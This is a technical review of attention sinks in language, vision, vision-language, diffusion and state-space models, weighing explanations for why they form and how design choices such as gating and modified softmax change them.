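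*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* measures how evenly heads spread their attention, with higher scores meaning broader mixing. In a range of models, the score drops from about 0.7 to between 0.3 and 0.4 after the first few layers. This is consistent with a network that mixes early and then stops, but heads that attend to the previous token also lower the score.

Over-mixing alone doesn't explain why sinks have short value vectors. As Fesser and colleagues point out, adding the same vector to every token doesn't change the differences between tokens, however long that vector is. A head could also avoid mixing by attending to the current token instead of a sink.

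### A fixed frame of reference

*What are you sinking?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2025) argues that sinks serve as fixed reference points. A head compares queries and keys largely by the angles between them, and a key that is the same in every text could give all tokens a common coordinate system. The paper describes three arrangements: a single reference point at the start of the text (Llama, Mistral and Gemma), several weaker ones (Qwen2.5 and Phi-2), and one at each end (BERT and XLM-RoBERTa).

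The best support is that the arrangement seems to depend on architecture rather than model size. In Llama models from 1 to 8 billion parameters, every head that specialized in one token chose the start marker, whereas in Qwen2.5-7B 65.4% of this specialization was on the comma. But Qwen2.5-7B had only seven specialized heads, compared with 120 in Llama-3.2-3B. It also averaged only 1.23 reference tokens, compared with 1.00, which is too few to describe as a network of reference points.

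Llama's position encoding rotates every query and key except those at the first position. An attention score depends only on the difference between the query's rotation and the key's, so rotating every position by the same extra angle would change no score. The lack of rotation at the first position therefore can't explain the first token's special role, contrary to what Ruscio and colleagues argue. It also couldn't explain the sinks that Ran-Milo and colleagues mention in models without position encodings.

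The timing is a bigger problem. Ruscio and colleagues say the frames emerge in the earliest stages of training, but their measure of sink concentration changed by at most 0.0013 between steps 0 and 8 in four Pythia models. Induction heads, which have to compare tokens, worked in OLMo 1B when almost no head had a sink. So comparing tokens doesn't require a sink, although a sink might still make later comparisons more stable.

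### Labels for groups of tokens

Only later tokens can attend to a sink in the middle of a text, so the sink can distinguish them from earlier ones. *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) is another version of the paper on sinks that "catch" and "tag" tokens. It adds a third step, "release", in which the residual stream carries the tags to layers that use them.

They show how this could work with a two-layer model that averages the numbers after a separator. For the input 4, 7, separator, 2, 6, the answer is 4. Each number $x$ has the vector $(x, -1)$, and the separator has $(0, -s)$ with a very large $s$. In the first layer, each number after the separator has an attention score of $s$ with the separator and much lower scores with the other numbers, so almost all its attention goes to the separator. The separator's value vector, $(0, s)$, then adds a large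 number, the tag, to the second coordinate of each of these numbers. The second layer attends only to tagged tokens and averages their first coordinates. The separator also adds $s$ to its own second coordinate, but this only brings it from $-s$ to near zero, so the separator is not tagged and stays out of the average.

Zhang and colleagues say that such tasks require the mechanism. Their theorem shows that the mechanism solves the task as $s$ grows, but doesn't rule out other solutions.

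In Phi-3 Medium, tokens that attended to different sinks in layer 3 still formed separate groups in layer 17. But tokens that share a later sink also tend to be neighbours in the text, which could keep them together without any tag. Zhang and colleagues also compared methods for deleting half the model's weights. A method that preserved the sinks scored about as well as two others on exam questions without worked examples, and its lead grew as examples were added to the prompt, up to five. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the tags help keep the examples separate. This is weak evidence for tagging, because the methods differ in much more than their effect on sinks.

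### What would separate the explanations

Zhang and colleagues accept that first-token sinks may switch heads off, and they use tagging to explain the later sinks, so the two accounts are compatible. Fesser and colleagues showed that training can produce both kinds of sink. They trained one small model to output zero for some tokens and copy the rest, and another to add information from one token to all the others. Both models developed a sink, but its value vector was almost zero in the first and of ordinary length in the second.

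The explanations make different predictions about the sink token's value vector and about models whose heads can output zero another way, such as through a learned gate.

| Explanation | Sink's value vector | Sinks once heads can switch off |
|---|---|---|
| No-op | Short | Mostly disappear |
| Over-mixing | Any length, if every token receives the same vector | Mostly disappear |
| Reference frame | No clear prediction | Remain |
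| Tagging | Long enough to leave a label | Remain |

*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that gates kept attention to the first token much lower throughout the training of a 410-million-parameter language model. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* adds that gates preserve or even improve performance, which counts against the idea that models need a sink as a reference frame. In a vision transformer, Fesser and colleagues found that gates removed the sinks with short value vectors, while sinks with ordinary value vectors rose from 0.09 to 3.80 per image. The sinks with ordinary value vectors must have some other function, possibly tagging tokens. Swapping the value vectors of two sinks in the same text would test this, because later layers that rely on the tags should then confuse the two groups of tokens.

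Experiments with gates can't distinguish the no-op account from over-mixing, since a head that is switched off doesn't mix tokens either. The no-op account does better at explaining why the Llama head is dormant on Wikipedia and active on code, because the head's depth is the same in both cases and a general need to limit mixing doesn't explain the difference. The over-mixing account still needs a test that trains models of different depths with the same total number of heads. If sinks still became stronger with depth, a surplus of idle heads would no longer be an obvious explanation.

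## Do models other than standard language models show the same pattern?

The softmax makes a sink useful to a head, and the causal mask mainly explains why the sink is usually the first token. Text encoders, image models and diffusion language models use a softmax without a causal mask, and they also form sinks. Their sinks are mostly tokens that a head can detect in any input, such as separators, punctuation and patches of plain background. Mamba, by contrast, processes tokens in causal order but has no softmax.

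### Text encoders

BERT's separators are the main sinks only in its middle layers. According to the survey by Su and colleagues, heads in the early layers attend most to the classification marker that opens every input, and heads in the deep layers to full stops and commas. The marker and the separator each have the same embedding in every text, so a head can find them without a mask.

In *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention*, Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025) saw much the same progression in a 12-layer BERT with texts of 128 tokens. In a single text, nearly all heads of the last layers had bright columns at full stops and commas. When they added up the attention tables of many texts, mainly the diagonal remained, presumably because punctuation falls in different places in each text. Averaging by position can show a first-token sink, but it would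 miss these punctuation columns.

They also report that each head tends to specialize in a different token, but this finding concerns head outputs and not attention weights. They compared the outputs of tokens $i$ and $j$ by their dot product:

$$o_i \cdot o_j = \sum_{k}\sum_{l} \alpha_{ik}\,\alpha_{jl}\,(v_k \cdot v_l)$$

They then kept the pairs with the highest values and looked for the token that occurred in most of them. In 1,000 texts, this token usually differed between heads.

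This is compatible with all the heads sharing the same sinks. If two tokens put nearly all their weight on a full stop with a short value vector, both outputs are short and their dot product is small. The highest dot products therefore tend to come from tokens that attend to something else. The dot product also grows with the length of the outputs, so one token with a very long output can dominate a head's list. Since the favoured token depends on the text, it isn't a pivot token.

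### Vision transformers and registers

Vision transformers usually add a classification token to the image patches, and this token comes to represent the whole image. Every token can attend to every other. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) describes a small share of patches, about 2% in the image model DINOv2, whose output vectors were far longer than the rest. These patches lay mostly in plain background and cluttered the attention maps.

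The remedy was to train the model with a few extra learnable tokens, called registers, that stand for no part of the image. Four registers eliminate the long patch vectors and add less than 2% to the computation. Registers have since become a routine component, and *ViT-5* (2026), an updated vision transformer design, includes four by default.

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the original experiments on more models. One experiment trains a simple classifier to name the object in an image from a single token. The "long" patches are the 2% with the longest vectors in each model.

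| Token given to the classifier | DINOv2 giant | OpenCLIP base | DINOv2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification token | 81.56% | 75.77% | 74.81% |
| Long patch | 68.33% | 69.48% | 57.00% |
| Ordinary patch | 50.04% | 59.22% | 55.61% |

In the giant model, a long patch contains more information about the whole image than an ordinary patch does, but less about its own location. A second classifier correctly located 45.48% of ordinary patches but only 7.60% of long ones. The small DINOv2 serves as a control because it has no real outliers, and its longest 2% of patches behave much like the others.

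Darcet and colleagues linked the outliers to large models, but in their re-test Baxevanakis and colleagues also found them in small versions of DeiT3 and OpenCLIP. They also found patches in the large DINOv2 that dominate the attention map although their vectors have an ordinary length. High attention and extreme activations are therefore separate properties in image models too. The original paper treated them as one because they coincide in the giant model.

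Models that process an image at several resolutions show yet another pattern. In one of them, PVT-b2, the position classifier correctly predicted the position of every long patch. PVT-b2's final grid has only 49 positions, so the longest 2% is about one patch per image, and the classifier would get this result if that patch were always in the same position.

Fesser and colleagues tracked attention through the layers of two DINOv2 models and one OpenCLIP model. The classification token is the main sink in the early layers, and patches are the main sinks in the deeper ones. Sinks are also specific to certain heads. In the large DINOv2, some heads have a sink for nearly 80% of images, while neighbouring heads never have one. When a model has registers, they receive most of the sink attention. The registers include both no-op and broadcast sinks, so adding registers moves the sinks out of the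 image patches without removing them.

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the outliers to a small set of neurons, a local cause similar to the feed-forward amplifier in Llama. Activating these neurons at a different patch moves the outlier there, and shifting their activity into an extra, untrained token has much the same effect as adding trained registers.

Adding registers to a finished model may not remove its outlier patches, though. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes a robot controller whose developers inserted eight registers into its image encoder and continued training. The outlier patches stayed as they were, and the registers barely changed. The developers then copied the position embeddings of the most affected patches into the registers and gave those patches averaged embeddings instead. After that, the attention maps followed the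 objects and the robot's grippers. This suggests that the sinks depended on learned position vectors, as in GPT-2, although the model had acquired other new tokens at the same time.

What registers hold is less clear. Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, split the activations of registers and outlier patches into separate features. They associate the registers with objects and the outliers with texture and background. Switching off the five most active register features lowered the image representation's similarity to the original by 48.17%, compared with 0.31% for outlier features.

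But the experiment used the small DINOv2, so its "outliers" are probably just the longest 2.37% in an ordinary range of lengths. Switching off the five least active register features did almost as much damage (47.05%), so the effect can't depend much on what the features represent.

### Multimodal models

A typical vision-language model has an image encoder, which turns the picture into a series of vectors, and a language model, which reads those vectors along with the text. Either network can have sinks among the image tokens, but a token that is a sink in one isn't necessarily a sink in the other.

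Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, separated the two kinds of sink in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They counted a token as an encoder sink if its final encoder vector had a length above 75. They averaged these vectors within each of 1,000 images, and the averages had a cosine similarity above 0.99 between images, so the cluster these tokens form barely changes with the picture. The paper illustrates the clusters with a t-SNE plot, but the evidence is the cosine similarities. The language model makes little use of these tokens.

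The language model's sinks are different image tokens. They have extreme values in the same two channels as the text sink in Llama-2-7B. After the second feed-forward block, their vectors point in almost the same direction as the start marker's. They too are similar across images (above 0.95) before the language model processes them, so something already distinguishes them at that point.

Removing either kind of sink, or both, barely changed LLaVA's average benchmark score, which was 52.7 before and 52.7 or 52.8 after. The attention that had gone to the language model's visual sinks shifted to text sinks in the system prompt. Another large group of image tokens is also nearly the same in every picture but receives hardly any attention. This group and the sinks together make up about 40% of all image tokens. A cluster that recurs across inputs therefore may not consist of sinks.

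Fan and colleagues conclude that encoder sinks are redundant placeholders, which seems to conflict with the classifier results above. But at a cosine similarity of 0.99, the image-specific part of a vector can still be a tenth as long as the whole vector, and a classifier could use that part. Averaging several tokens per image also hides some of the differences between them. The pruning result shows that LLaVA's language model doesn't need these tokens, but it doesn't show whether they contain information about the image, which may differ between encoders.

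The language model also largely determines whether visual sinks form in it. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* examined ten models and measured the attention from the question to the image. In seven of them, a few sinks received 24% to 81% of this attention. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B have the same image encoder but different language models, and the sinks' share is 2% in the first and 24% in the second. The share also depends on model size, at 66% in Qwen3-VL-8B and 12% in the 2B version.

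In these models, a visual sink is an image token whose key points in the same direction as the key of the text sink. To test this, the paper gave eight random image tokens the text sink's key, and those tokens received 91% to 97% of the attention within the image. With a random key of the same length, they received at most 9%. Removing the shared direction from real visual sinks moved the attention they had received back to the text sink, and the models' answers hardly changed. This agrees with the pruning result in LLaVA.

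Gemma-4 is an exception. Most of its layers can attend only to a window of recent tokens, and the text sink is often too far back to be in the question's window. A few image tokens then serve as sinks instead. When the researchers shrank the image until the whole prompt fitted into the window, a third to a half of the question's attention moved back to the text. The substitute image tokens have value vectors of ordinary size and dominate the attention output of their layers, so removing them would do harm.

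Vision-language models also offer a test of the causal-mask explanation. *BOS Summary* lets the start marker attend to the entire prompt in one layer and leaves the mask unchanged for all other tokens. In later layers, the marker then receives less attention and the content of the prompt receives more. This fits the idea that a token becomes a strong sink in such models because it can attend only to itself.

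### Diffusion language models

A masked diffusion language model starts with mask tokens and replaces them with words over many steps, usually starting with its most confident predictions. Each token can attend to tokens before and after it. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (Rulli, Petruzzi et al., 2025) studied three such models and found sinks in all of them, often in the middle or at the end of the text.

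Many of these sinks move. In LLaDA-8B, trained from the start as a diffusion model, a sink often stays in place for several steps and then vanishes, though one lasted only a single step. Dream-7B began as an ordinary language model, and its sinks tend to start at the rightmost mask token and shift left as words appear. In MMaDA-8B, a multimodal model derived from LLaDA, most sinks stay in place. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that the dominant tokens also change between steps in models that generate images. However, it defines a sink as the token that receives the most attention at each step, so every step has a sink by definition, even when attention is spread fairly evenly.

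In LLaDA, 36.8% of the sinks are line breaks and 36.6% are mask tokens. Rulli and colleagues collected these figures while the model generated 128 tokens in 128 steps, so on average about half of the generated positions were still masks. Mask tokens may therefore be frequent sinks only because there are so many of them. Line breaks are much rarer in text, so their share points to a preference for them as sinks.

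The threshold is also lenient. As printed, the definition requires a token's average weight to exceed that of the others by 3, which is impossible because the average can't exceed 1. The definition makes sense if it refers to column totals, but then a token in a 64-token text would qualify with about 6% of the attention, whereas Gu and colleagues require 30%.

Rulli and colleagues tested how much the models depend on their sinks by blocking attention to the strongest sinks while the models solved school mathematics problems. The table shows the share of correct answers.

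| Sinks blocked | Dream-7B | LLaDA-8B | MMaDA-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.01 |

The contrast with Llama is too large to be an accident. Rulli and colleagues suggest that a diffusion model can postpone predicting the words that the missing sink makes uncertain. But the test also affected the models differently. It chose which tokens to block based on the attention at the previous step, so it missed any sink that had just moved. Llama's sink stays in place, so the test always blocked it.

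In *One Token Is Enough*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested whether a fixed sink would help. They confirmed that moving sinks have short value vectors, with an average length of 2.36 in LLaDA compared with 7.60 for other tokens. They then trained diffusion models with an extra token that attends only to itself but that all other tokens can attend to, just like the first token under a causal mask. The averages below are over the paper's eight benchmarks.

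| Model | Without the extra token | With it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, started from Qwen2.5 | 40.6 | 45.8 |
| 1.5B, started from Qwen2.5 | 53.9 | 55.4 |
| 0.5B, trained from scratch | 34.4 | 39.9 |

Not every score rose. In the model trained from scratch, accuracy on the harder of two sets of science questions fell from 25.09% to 22.35%. The gain is also much smaller in the largest model, so it may shrink further in even larger models.

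In the two models that started from Qwen2.5, the extra token attracted a large share of the attention in the middle layers, and its value vectors became short. Placing it at the end of the text worked about as well as placing it at the beginning, and adding two or four such tokens brought no further benefit. The gains remained when its value vector was forced to zero in every layer. This is good evidence for the no-op account, because the token helped even though it contributed nothing to the output. Zhang, Xie and colleagues attribute the improvement to stability, but they didn't compare the fixed token with a moving one that also contributes nothing, so the gains may come simply from having a token that can receive attention without affecting the output.

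### Mamba

Mamba is a state-space model. It reads a text from left to right and keeps a running memory, which it updates at every token, so it has no attention weights to measure. But one can unroll the updates and write each output as a sum over the earlier inputs. Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*, use the coefficients of this sum as a "hidden attention". In a single channel, the coefficient from token $l$ to an earlier token $j$ is

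$$A_{lj} = (x_l^{\top} S\, x_j)\;\Delta(x_j)\;\exp\Big(-a\sum_{k=j+1}^{l}\Delta(x_k)\Big)$$

The first factor compares the two tokens, much as a query-key score does. $\Delta$ is a positive step size that depends on the token, and the exponential decay weakens a token's influence with every later token.

They computed a sink score by adapting the sink ratio of Gu and colleagues, with channels in place of heads. They sampled 200 of the 4,096 channels in each layer of Falcon-Mamba-7B and kept the threshold of 0.3. The first token's score rises with depth, and in the last layers it far exceeds the score of any other position.

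The score doesn't measure quite the same thing as in a transformer. Softmax weights are shares of a fixed total, whereas these coefficients can be negative and don't add up to 1. Suppose three tokens have the coefficients 0.5, −0.4 and 0.1. The first token's share is 50% of the sum of absolute values but 250% of the plain sum. Such a score can show that the first token has a large influence on later outputs, but its size isn't comparable to a transformer's sink ratio.

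Mamba also lacks the usual reason for a sink. A Mamba layer can output almost nothing by making all its coefficients small, so it doesn't need a place for surplus attention. Nguyen and colleagues propose a different cause. They prove that, in a simplified model whose channels share the same parameters, the later tokens line up with the first token or point in exactly the opposite direction for almost all starting configurations. The first token stays where it is because nothing precedes it, so causal order alone gives it this special role, without a softmax.

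However, this alignment doesn't explain the measured coefficients. If all the tokens point in the same direction, the formula's first two factors are the same for every earlier token, and only the decay differs. The nearest token then gets the largest coefficient and the first token the smallest. With a decay of 10% per token, the first of 64 tokens would have about 0.1% of the influence that the current token has on its own output. The trained model must therefore keep the decay very weak in many channels or give the first token an unusually large step size. The theorem doesn't cover either possibility.

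### The families compared

| Family | Causal order | Usual sinks | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoders | No | Classification marker, separators, then full stops and commas | Strong: direct attention measurements, in BERT |
| Vision transformers | No | Classification token in early layers; background patches or registers later | Strong, but many studies measure vector length instead of attention |
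| Vision-language models | In the language model | Text sink and a few image tokens with a similar key | Strong: seven of ten models, with interventions on the keys |
| Diffusion language models | No | Line breaks and mask tokens, often moving between steps | Moderate: three models and a lenient threshold |
| Mamba | Yes | First token, especially in late layers | Limited: one model and a different kind of score |

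## Which design and training choices strengthen or remove the pattern?

Researchers can test what produces a sink by training one kind of model several times and changing a single setting each time. This is more informative than comparing BERT, DINOv2 and Mamba, which differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the cause. Sun and colleagues did this with a Llama-style model of 7 billion parameters, and Gu and colleagues with one of about 60 million, not counting embeddings. Sinks still formed after most of the changes. Giving each head another way to output almost nothing removes them most reliably.

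### Head size, normalization and feed-forward blocks

The standard model in Sun and colleagues' experiments has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and each query and key has 128 numbers. They give its training budget as 100 billion tokens, but their listed settings, 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens each, come to 10 billion. On texts of 64 tokens, its sink ratio is 46.0%, and its perplexity is 10.1.

Shrinking the queries and keys from 128 numbers to 8 cut the sink ratio to 4.1%. But it also reduced the attention blocks' total width to a sixteenth, and perplexity rose to 11.3, so this comparison does not separate the effect of head size from that of the whole block's capacity. Another series of runs keeps the total width at 4,096 and divides it into more or fewer heads. The counts of sink heads below are calculated from the ratios.

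| Numbers per head | Heads per layer | Sink ratio | Sink heads in the model | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 512 | 11.0% | about 1,800 | 10.7 |
| 16 | 256 | 30.8% | about 2,520 | 10.4 |
| 32 | 128 | 41.1% | about 1,680 | 10.3 |
| 64 | 64 | 44.1% | about 900 | 10.2 |
| 128 | 32 | 46.0% | about 470 | 10.1 |
| 256 | 16 | 52.1% | about 270 | 10.1 |

Even at a constant total width, the share of sink heads rises with head size, although their number mostly falls. The rising share fits Sun and colleagues' explanation that a head needs enough dimensions to keep the sink's key apart from the other keys. Gu and colleagues found that the division into heads did not affect whether sinks emerge. That is compatible with these results, since some sinks emerged in all six of these models.

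Changing the normalization can shrink extreme activations without removing sinks. Sandwich normalization, which normalizes the output of each block as well as its input, lowered the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 but left the sink ratio at 44.7%. Another run replaced RMSNorm with DynamicTanh, which squashes each number separately and so, unlike RMSNorm, cannot turn a token with one huge channel into a nearly constant vector. The largest activation fell to 153, but the sink ratio rose to 61.0%. Sinks in this model must therefore form in another way, which Sun and colleagues do not identify.

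The feed-forward block isn't essential either. The sink ratio was 69.3% with the older two-matrix design, 58.9% with a single linear layer, and 73.9% when extra attention replaced every feed-forward block. Llama's gated block, which strongly amplifies one direction, had the lowest ratio of the four.

In Gu and colleagues' smaller models, the sink ratio was 18.18% with Llama's rotary position encoding, 20.35% with no position encoding, and 33.13% with learned position vectors. Moving the normalization from before each block to after it gave a sink ratio of 13.54%.

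### Optimization and training data

Sun and colleagues suggest that the sink ratio indicates how well the optimization is going, but only some of their runs fit this. Training with a quarter of the standard learning rate gave a ratio of 18.6% and a perplexity of 11.8, while training on twice as many tokens gave 63.3% and 9.5. However, keeping the learning rate constant after the warm-up, which they count as a favourable setting, raised the ratio to 56.8% but worsened perplexity to 10.7. The model with linear feed-forward layers also had many sinks, yet its perplexity of 12.5 was the worst in its group.

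In the small models, increasing weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, can also produce more sinks without improving the model. When Gu and colleagues raised weight decay from 0.1 to 0.5, the sink ratio rose from 18.18% to 41.08% and the validation loss got slightly worse, from 3.73 to 3.80. At 5.0 the model hardly learned anything and had almost no sinks, because a model has to learn reasonably well before sinks appear.

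The training data can also move the sink. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first token of every training text with a random vocabulary item, the first-token sink ratio rose to 27.03%. When they randomized the first two tokens, the sink moved to the second token, where the ratio was 14.08%, compared with 1.98% at the first. The sink also moved to a fixed token that always appeared in second or third place. These experiments show that a model can learn to use a nearby token as the sink, even though the causal mask makes the first token the easiest choice.

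### Which positions count towards the loss

A language model normally learns from its predictions at every position in a text. Sun and colleagues trained models whose loss covered only part of each text.

| Positions in the loss | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
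| 2,048 to 4,096 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

The three models trained on the ranges 1 to 4,096, 1,024 to 5,120 and 2,048 to 6,144 each learned from about 4,096 positions per text. Their ratios are 46.0%, 8.0% and 5.8%, so having fewer training positions cannot explain the drop. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks serve short-range prediction, because a head that gives most of its weight to the first token can ignore distant text.

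They may have found low sink ratios because they measured only short texts. They computed every ratio on texts of 64 tokens, and four of the six models were never trained to predict tokens that early in a text. The low ratios show that few heads have a sink at these early positions, but they are weak evidence about the later positions, where the models were trained to predict. The huge activations in these models also suggest that some token still has a special role. Measuring the attention from queries beyond position 2,048 would show whether more heads have a sink at the later positions.

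*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* found a similar effect in models of about a million parameters. Each model had to find a value hidden in a text and name it at the end. The first token received 31.6% of the attention when the loss also covered ordinary prediction at every position, and 4.9% when it covered only the answer. With the answer-only loss, the model found the value about as often (33.3% compared with 32.0%). The 4.9% average also comes mostly from queries at positions whose predictions were not included in the loss.

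### How much a single run can show

In the same small models, three training runs that differed only in their random seed sent 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5% of their attention to the first token. Sun and colleagues report one figure for each setting and don't estimate the variation between runs. Models of 7 billion parameters may vary much less, but without repeated runs it is unclear whether the drop from 46.0% to 44.7% under sandwich normalization is due to the normalization or to chance. That single run is still enough to show that a strong sink can exist alongside much smaller activations.

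The consistent trend across the six runs at constant total width is better evidence than a single difference would be. If head size had no effect, the chance of the runs falling in exactly rising order would be 1 in 720. The results for gates are even more reliable, because two teams obtained them with different models.

### Gated attention

A gate multiplies the output of a head by numbers between 0 and 1. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, write it as

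$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW_\theta), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $Y$ holds the head outputs, $X$ the normalized vectors of the tokens that ask the queries, and $W_\theta$ the gate's learned weights. If the gate's value for a token is close to 0, the head adds almost nothing there, wherever its attention goes, so it no longer needs a sink for this.

They compared several gates in a model with 15 billion parameters that uses 2.54 billion of them for each token. They trained each version on 400 billion tokens. The activation column gives the largest value in each layer, averaged over the layers.

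| Gate | Average gate value | Attention to first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| Separate for each number in a head's output | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| One per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| Shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| On the value vectors | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
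| Restricted to values from 0.5 to 1 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

Much of the sink returns when the gate is weakened in any one of four ways. A gate shared across heads cannot turn off one head while leaving another on. A gate on the value vectors depends on the attended token rather than the query token. A gate with the same value for every input cannot turn a head off for one token and on for the next, and a gate that never falls below 0.5 cannot turn a head off at all.

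Qiu and colleagues also measured the size of the attention layers' outputs. In the gated model, the gate reduced the average size from 0.71 to 0.05, about the same as in the ungated model. The gates therefore keep the amount added to the residual stream about as small as sinks do in the ungated model, which is good support for the no-op account.

Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison in their 7-billion-parameter model. When gates depended on the token's current vector, the sink ratio was 4.5% with a separate gate on each number, 6.4% with one gate per head, and 31.2% with a single gate for all heads. With fixed gates, the ratios were 42.2%, 41.3% and 44.3%, respectively. A gate that depended only on position gave 41.1%, and one that depended only on the token's original embedding gave 31.1%. A fixed gate multiplies the output in the same place as one that depends on the current vector,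 so comparing the two isolates the effect of responding to context.

The lower perplexity in the first of these studies does not prove that sinks hurt a model, because the gate restricted to values above 0.5 achieved nearly half of the full improvement while 45.1% of the attention still went to the first token. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the gate making the model more expressive, which is unrelated to sinks. Without a gate between them, the value and output matrices act as one linear map. The extra parameters explain little of the gain, because one gate per head adds only 1.6 million.

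Gates also made training more stable. In a 48-layer model with a high learning rate, perplexity was 9.195 without a gate and 7.325 with one. Smaller activations may be part of the reason but cannot be all of it, because clipping the block outputs at 300 or 100 did not prevent the instability.

A gate doesn't weaken the attention sink until the model has learned to close it. In the million-parameter models of *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, the average gate value after 1,500 steps was 0.686, compared with 0.116 in the large model. Attention to the first token was 26.1% with the gate and 31.6% without it, a difference far smaller than the spread between seeds.

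### A larger softmax denominator

The softmax can also let a head output little if its weights no longer have to sum to 1. Miller (2023), in *Attention Is Off By One*, a blog post, argued that the attention formula contains a bug. The proposed repair adds 1 to the denominator. Later designs replace the 1 with a learned term:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}$$

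Setting $b = 0$ gives Miller's version, as *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) points out. OpenAI's gpt-oss models learn a separate $b$, called a sink logit, for each head. According to *Heads of Security* (2026), each head in those models appends $b$ to its list of scores, applies the ordinary softmax, and discards the share that goes to $b$ without rescaling the rest. This is equivalent to adding an imaginary token with a score of $b$ and a value vector of zero.

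With the extra term, a head that lowers all its scores together also lowers its output, which is impossible with an ordinary softmax. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that the result is exactly the ordinary head output multiplied by a gate:

$$o_i' = \sigma(\ln Z_i - b)\, o_i, \qquad Z_i = \sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}$$

Multiplying and dividing each new weight by $Z_i$ gives the old weight times $Z_i/(Z_i + e^b)$, which is the sigmoid above.

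According to the same paper, the gate closes when the scores are spread over many tokens and opens when they are concentrated. That holds only when comparing texts of similar length, because $Z_i$ also grows with the number of tokens. The following values come from the formula.

| Scores | $\ln Z_i$ | Gate with $b=0$ | Gate with $b=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens, all 0 | 2.30 | 0.909 | 0.063 |
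| 10 tokens, one 5 and the others 0 | 5.06 | 0.994 | 0.515 |
| 4,096 tokens, all 0 | 8.32 | 0.9998 | 0.965 |

With $b=5$, the gate works as intended with ten tokens, but it is almost fully open with 4,096 tokens that match nothing. For Miller's version to reduce a head's output to 5%, every score must fall to about −5.2 with ten tokens and −11.3 with 4,096. A separate gate like the one Qiu and colleagues use avoids this problem because its value does not depend on the number of tokens.

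Adding 1 can still work very well. In their survey, Su and colleagues report that it reduced first-token attention from 65% to 3.3% in the experiments of *From Attention to Activation*, a 2024 paper by Kaul and colleagues. Su and colleagues also credit the change with reducing kurtosis, a measure of how extreme the activations are, from 1,657 to 3.1. But they give the same figures for a new optimizer from the same paper, so the figures can't show the effect of either change alone.

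Gu and colleagues gave each head a learned extra key whose value vector is zero and whose score, unlike a fixed $b$, depends on the query. The sink moved to this key, with a sink ratio of 73.34% there and 0.00% at the first token, and the loss barely changed (3.72 compared with 3.73). They then gave the extra key a fixed nonzero value vector and increased its norm. At a norm of 20, in one of the two directions they tried, the ratio at the extra key fell to 1.51% and the ratio at the first token rose to 25.88%. A learned value vector without an extra key left the first-token sink almost unchanged, at 17.53%. So heads need a key to use as a sink, and they stop using it if its value vector disturbs the output.

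*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* still found sinks at the first token of the released 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model, which has sink logits. Their strength rises and falls from layer to layer, probably because every other layer can attend only to nearby tokens. The paper suggests that the model still needs the first token because a sink logit has no value vector and so cannot add a constant to the output. But the extra key of Gu and colleagues had no value vector either, and it entirely replaced the first token as the sink. Their model was much smaller, so scale could explain the difference. Another possible explanation is that the score of their extra key varied with the query, while a sink logit is the same for every query.

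### Attention without a fixed total

Sigmoid attention computes each weight separately, as $\alpha_{ij} = \sigma(s_{ij})$, so a head can make every weight small and doesn't have to place leftover attention on any token. Gu and colleagues found a sink ratio of 0.44% with sigmoid attention and 18.18% with softmax, and the loss was slightly lower with sigmoid. They divided each sigmoid weight by the sum of the weights before computing the ratio, because sigmoid weights have no fixed total.

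A control run used the same sigmoid but forced the weights to sum to 1 during training, and the ratio rose to 30.24%. Fixing the sum therefore matters more than using the exponential function. At a billion parameters, unnormalized sigmoid attention lowered the ratio from 45.11% to 2.46% but raised the loss slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

Long texts are also difficult for this design. A token with a score of −5 gets a weight of 0.0067. Ten such tokens have a combined weight of 0.07, but 4,096 of them add up to 27. As the text grows, a head therefore has to lower its scores further or rely on the value vectors to cancel each other out.

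Su and colleagues also list new optimizers and extra loss terms as remedies for sinks, but the results they give for these mostly concern extreme activations. For example, a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained with the optimizer Muon and other changes had no extreme activations after a trillion training tokens. This doesn't show that the sinks are gone, since sandwich normalization reduced activations but left the sinks in place.

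### Released models

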